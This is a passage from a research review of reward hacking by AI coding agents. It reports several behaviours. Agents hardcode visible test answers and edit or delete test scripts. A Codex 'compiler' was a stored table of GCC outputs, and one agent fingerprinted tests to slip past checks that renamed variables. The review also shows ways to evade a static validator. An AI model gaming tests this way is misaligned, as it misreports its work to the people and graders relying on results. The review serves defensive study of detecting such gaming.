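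Nine of the problems had faulty tests. On the other 145, OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5) hardcoded answers once, Anthropic's Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) three times and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) never. Claude Code much more often wrote what the researchers call a heuristic, a program with some method behind it that doesn't work in general. One kind of heuristic searches small inputs exhaustively and prints 0 for every large one. Adding up the three agents' results gives these counts:

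| Result | Honest attempt | Heuristic | Hardcoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed visible and held-out tests | 258 | 3 | 0 |
| Passed only the visible tests | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Failed a visible test | 132 | 25 | 2 |

(The table leaves out six correct programs by Gemini, which had edited or deleted the test script.)

The held-out tests flagged nine programs, but only two were hardcoded. Four others were genuine attempts at a solution, of which three were too slow and one missed a special case.

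Hardcoding was far more common on the nine faulty problems, with four cases for Codex, three for Claude Code and two for Gemini. Some of these problems have several right answers, but their tests accept only one, chosen arbitrarily, where a contest judge would have written a custom checker to accept them all. An agent can hardly pass such tests without copying the expected answer.

Gabor and colleagues also gave a language model the problem statement and the finished program and asked it to classify the solution. On the problems without faults, GPT-4.1 and an older Claude model agreed with the human reviewers every time. GPT-5 made one mistake, flagging a legitimate program because it contained an adjustable parameter. The whole comparison had only 12 true cases among 308 programs. The human reviewers mainly checked programs that some detector had flagged, so they could have missed a trick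 that no detector caught.

The researchers later ran newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, under the same setup. Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less as they became more capable, but stronger models also solve more of these problems honestly, and the hacking may have moved to harder tasks. The measured hacking rate also depends on the detection method. Gabor and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4, in which 5% of attempts failed held-out tests and a classifier flagged 14%.

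### Copied values and stored samples

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) looked for values that a model had copied from the tests. They first trained small models on arithmetic puzzles in which the model could rewrite the test file, and several learned to do so. They then gave the trained models ordinary programming problems to see whether the behaviour carried over. The models could see up to three tests for each problem, and the rest were hidden.

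A monitor, GPT-5 nano, read each program along with both sets of tests and flagged programs that copied values from the visible tests or returned a constant that happened to pass. Among Qwen2.5-7B's programs that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, the flagged share rose from 3% before training to 38% afterwards. For a coding version of the model, it rose from 4% to 41%. On harder problems from LeetCode, a site for practising job-interview questions, the share for the trained models was between 10% and 14%.

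One flagged program had to add up a list of numbers after transforming some of them. It returned 6 for the list 1, 2, 3 and 14 for the list 1, 4, 9, which were the correct answers to the two visible tests, and 0 for anything else. Another had to find the largest divisor of n smaller than n. Both visible tests were primes, for which the answer is 1, so the program always returned 1.

People who labelled the same programs agreed with the monitor in 75% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. The monitor is too imprecise to prove that a single program hardcodes its answers, but errors of this size could hardly explain a rise from 3% to 38%.

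In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on artificial contest problems and read 700 rollouts by hand, four for each of 175 LiveCodeBench problems. Sixty contained a hacking pattern. Of these, 56 stored the answers to the samples and four printed a constant or a similarly empty guess. All but one of the 60 programs failed every hidden test. The exception passed because it also contained a correct algorithm.

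Most of the programs that failed the hidden tests in Wu and colleagues' experiment were not hardcoded. They count 566 passing rollouts out of 700, which leaves 134 failures, and the 59 hardcoded programs make up 44% of those. The true share may be lower, because 566 passes is a rate of 81%, while their best model scores only 63.4% on this benchmark, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. At a pass rate of 63.4%, there would be about 256 failures, 23% of them hardcoded.

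### What visible and hidden results can prove

Suppose a model tackles the prime-counting problem with the two samples, n = 10 and n = 100, as visible tests and 20 hidden ones. There are four possible combinations of results:

| Visible tests | Hidden tests | Programs that can get this result | What a judge may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | A correct sieve, a table of all 10,000 answers, or a wrong program whose mistake no test triggers | Accept it. Stored sample answers can't explain the result, but the program may still be wrong |
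| Pass | Fail | Stored sample answers, an honest bug, or a correct method that is too slow | The program is not good enough. Only its code can show whether it is hardcoded |
| Fail | Pass | A program with a rare bug that a visible test happens to trigger, or a correct program if a visible test is faulty | Check the failed test, then reject the program or repair the test |
| Fail | Fail | An honest attempt, or a table that is incomplete or has wrong entries | Reject it. The result shows nothing about how the program works |

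A program can pass every test and still use a shortcut. In EvilGenie, three heuristics written by Claude Code passed both the visible and the held-out tests because the tests covered the possible inputs poorly. Holding back some of the tests doesn't help when all of them share the same weakness. On the problems with faulty tests, three programs that the reviewers classed as hacks also passed both sets. If the hidden tests leak, or appear many times in the model's training, a table of their answers can pass too.

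An honest program can also pass both samples and fail nearly all the hidden tests, like a program that stores only the two sample answers. For example, if its author reserved a list of 101 positions because the larger sample has n = 100, the program would crash for every larger n.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in larger programs. They gave agents 30 tasks, such as writing a C compiler or a database, and compared pass rates on visible tests of single features with those on hidden tests that combined the features. One "compiler" by Codex was a 2,900-line table. The agent had run the visible test programs through GCC, a real compiler, and stored their outputs in the table. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

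But agents also wrote databases with no hardcoded answers that passed every visible test and only 35% of the hidden ones. The code handled each type of query separately and couldn't combine different types. Deliberate tricks like the compiler table were rare.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between the two pass rates the "reward hacking gap", while Khalifa and colleagues argue that failing the hidden tests is not by itself evidence of hacking. The gap is a sensible measure of how much the visible tests overstate a program's quality. But Khalifa and colleagues are right when it comes to deciding whether a particular program is hardcoded, since the database has a gap of 65 points and no stored answers.

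The third combination, failing a visible test but passing the hidden ones, is easy to overlook. If n = 25 were a visible test, the sieve with the mistyped `<` would fail it but probably pass 20 random hidden tests. Gabor and colleagues put every program that failed a visible test into one group, so their results don't show how often this happened.

A hardcoded program may fail the visible tests as well as the hidden ones. On the problems without faults, Claude Code wrote three hardcoded programs, two of which stored only some of the visible answers and so failed even the visible tests. A grader that rewards only complete success can ignore such programs, but anyone measuring how often a model tries to hardcode has to count them.

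### Two programs that store answers

The rules of programming contests can be tried on two short programs for the same prime-counting problem. `samples_only.py` is a shorter version of the earlier program that stores only the sample answers:

```python
n = int(input())
print({10: 4, 100: 25}.get(n, 0))
```

`checkpoints.py` stores the number of primes below 0, 1,000, 2,000 and so on, then counts the remaining primes up to n by trial division:

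```python
before = [0, 168, 303, 430, 550, 669, 783, 900, 1007, 1117, 1229]
n = int(input())
start = n // 1000 * 1000
total = before[n // 1000]
for k in range(max(start, 2), n + 1):
    if all(k % d for d in range(2, int(k ** 0.5) + 1)):
        total += 1
print(total)
```

Both contain precomputed answers and both pass the samples, but `samples_only.py` is right for only three inputs and `checkpoints.py` for all 10,000.

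| Rule | `samples_only.py` | `checkpoints.py` |
|---|---|---|
| 20 fresh random tests | Passes 0.006 on average | Passes all 20 |
| Source-length limit of 50 KiB, as at the IOI | Accepted | Accepted |
| Source-length limit of 200 bytes | Accepted | Rejected |
| Static validator that allows at most ten numbers | Accepted | Rejected |
| Static validator that looks for values from the samples | Rejected | Accepted |
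| A careful reader | Rejects it | Accepts it after checking the stored numbers |

### Drawing fresh tests

Fresh tests distinguish the two programs without requiring a definition of a table. But the IOI's rule doesn't specify which tests count as "equivalent", and a training run showed how much this matters.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as a team of agents. In one of the 147 training environments, the team had to write a C compiler and had access to both the test programs and GCC. To catch lookup tables, the grader also ran each compiler on copies of the test programs with different variable names and spacing.

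One agent ran the test programs through GCC and stored each output under a fingerprint that ignored names, comments and spacing. Its table still matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247 points, while the best genuine compiler scored 289. The researchers then made deeper changes, such as writing constants differently and adding unnecessary brackets, and the table failed to match 98.6% of the programs.

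The altered programs produced the same outputs as the originals, so the stored answers remained correct and the agent only had to work out which one to use. A better fingerprint might also have survived the deeper changes. Zarov and colleagues conclude that only newly generated programs solve the problem completely; for prime counting, a new seed is enough.

Renaming the objects in a problem can be enough on its own to expose a hardcoded answer if the answer depends on their names. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) tests models on puzzles in which they must find a rule that explains, for example, why some trains go east. A model can cheat by listing the eastbound trains by name. The checker therefore renames all the trains and leaves properties such as colour and length unchanged, so a list of names fails while a rule about colour still works.

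In two experiments, researchers used some form of fresh test to check compilers and logical rules written by models. Neither experiment used the easier method of regenerating the tests with a new random seed.

### Limiting length and checking the source

A source-length limit cannot reject the hardcoded program here without also rejecting the two sound ones, because the hardcoded program, `samples_only.py`, is the shortest. It is about 50 bytes long, while the ordinary sieve is about 190 and `checkpoints.py` about 260.

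Length limits can also fail with larger programs. The agent in Zhao and colleagues' experiment wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines before it wrote its 2,900-line table. The compiler passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A limit between the two lengths would have rejected the compiler and kept the table. The search procedure had no length limit but also kept the table, because it selected whichever program scored higher on the visible tests. For model-written programs, a length limit remains an unpromising proposal, which none of these researchers tried as a defence.

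A static validator that counts numbers fails for the same reason, since `checkpoints.py` contains four times as many numbers as `samples_only.py`. Searching for values from the samples works better:

```python
import re

def copies_samples(source):
    numbers = set(re.findall(r"\d+", source))
    return {"10", "4", "100", "25"} <= numbers
```

This function returns `True` if all four sample values appear in the source, as they do in `samples_only.py`. It returns `False` for `checkpoints.py` and the sieve. But if the problem's only sample had been n = 1,000 with answer 168, the same kind of check would have flagged `checkpoints.py`, which contains both numbers for good reasons. A model could also avoid detection by writing `5 * 5` instead of `25`. If the check affected the reward, training would favour programs that evade it this way.

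Researchers have used static checks on model-written code, but for rules that are easier to define than a limit on stored constants. In another of Zarov and colleagues' environments, agents had to write a database server in Rust, and one submitted a Rust program that merely started a server written in Python. In response, the researchers inspected each program before running it and rejected any that could start another program.

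Even clear rules cause false alarms. Zarov and colleagues list 23 environments in which they had to fix problems such as honest programs being blocked or results being hidden. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) applies 29 static checks to control programs written by models, including one for programs whose output never changes. One of its security checks kept issuing false warnings because it didn't recognise names defined inside nested functions.

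### Reading the code

A reader can tell the two prime-counting programs apart by what each does with an input that isn't in its table. `samples_only.py` prints 0, and `checkpoints.py` counts the primes. The reader then has to check the numbers stored in `checkpoints.py`, because one wrong entry would give wrong answers for up to 1,000 inputs and nobody would notice it by eye. Eleven tests, at n = 1, 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 10,000, are enough to check every entry.

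The instructions for a model judge need to allow for legitimate precomputation. Gabor and colleagues told their judge that returning specific outputs for known test inputs, without solving the general problem, is hacking, but that recognising patterns in the input and returning precomputed answers may be "valid optimization". A judge given only the first instruction might penalise `checkpoints.py`.

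Developers have adopted this contest practice more directly than any other. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), a model judge read every submission that passed the tests during training, and those it classified as successful hacks got no reward. The tasks were changes to existing software, not contest problems.

A model that judges whether programs contain hardcoded answers has to be very accurate if hacks are rare. In Wu and colleagues' sample, one of the 566 passing programs contained a hacking pattern, or about two in 1,000. In EvilGenie, GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 1% of the honest programs. At those rates, a judge reading 1,000 passing programs would flag about ten honest ones and at most two hacks, so most of the programs it penalised would be honest. If 38% of the passing programs copied test values, as in Khalifa and colleagues' HumanEval experiment, nearly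 all the penalised programs would be hacks. It therefore makes sense to measure how common hardcoding is before giving a judge control over rewards.

Khalifa and colleagues found that penalties can work when detection is reliable. In their arithmetic puzzles, cheating always meant changing a file, which a simple comparison detects. They reduced the reward for cheating by up to 75%. With larger penalties, the trained model also copied fewer answers on ordinary programming problems. The rate fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on the LeetCode problems.

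Judges do much worse on longer work. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a set of 517 conversations between users and coding agents, averaging 26 messages each. A language model wrote the conversations and software engineers checked them. Of these, 268 contain at least one of 54 types of hack.

GPT-5.2, the best model tested, had a macro F1 score of 45% on TRACE when it saw one conversation at a time. Macro F1 combines missed hacks and false alarms into a score for each of the two classes, then averages the two scores, so the 45% is not the share of hacks caught. Flipping a coin for every conversation would score about 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 never raised a false alarm but missed most of the hacks.

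GPT-5.2's score rose to 63% when it could compare up to ten conversations, and all the models did better when most of the other conversations were clean. A coding RL grader can make such comparisons because the model writes several programs for each problem. A program that looks up n in a short list would stand out among seven that use a sieve. Zarov and colleagues compared scores in a similar way and investigated whenever many attempts had exactly the same score. In a task to build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a code format used by web browsers, 53 of 225 attempts got the same score that a program would get by printing "error" for every input.

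The low scores on TRACE are consistent with the good results in EvilGenie, because the models identified mechanical tricks, such as code aimed at particular test cases, more easily than hacks that depended on context. A short contest program with stored answers is about the easiest case for a judge to detect.

### Declaring a task output-only

All these rules assume the model should write a general program. If the task instead gave the model the 20 values of n and asked for 20 numbers, as in an output-only task at the IOI, a list of stored answers would be a correct solution, and rewarding it would not teach the model to break a rule.

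But, as in a contest, the answers wouldn't show how the model found them. The model could submit the output of a program that crashes for n = 10,000, as long as 10,000 wasn't among the 20 values. An output-only task therefore doesn't reward working on new inputs or running within a time limit, which matters if the aim is to teach models to write programs that do both.

None of these studies trained a model on tasks labelled in this way. The nearest experiments use inoculation prompting, which asks for an unwanted behaviour during training so that the model shows less of it when the request is absent. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples and removed it afterwards, the model answered in English but often still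 used capitals. The suggested explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

Khalifa and colleagues told two models during reward-based training that they could override the test file, and the models did so nearly every time. Once the researchers removed the sentence allowing this, the cheating almost disappeared. But the model whose progress they tracked got worse at solving the puzzles early in training and only partly recovered, presumably because it was rewarded without solving them.

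The instruction also has to describe the behaviour it is meant to prevent. In another of Tan and colleagues' experiments, the training examples showed reward hacking, and the added instruction described the model as malicious. This made the model less likely to behave badly in unrelated conversations but did not stop it from reward hacking.

An output-only label makes stored answers correct, whereas the behaviour requested by an inoculation prompt remains wrong. A model might therefore learn to store answers only for tasks with that label, but this is untested. Trainers who want both skills could combine the two kinds of subtask in one task, as in "Triple Peaks".
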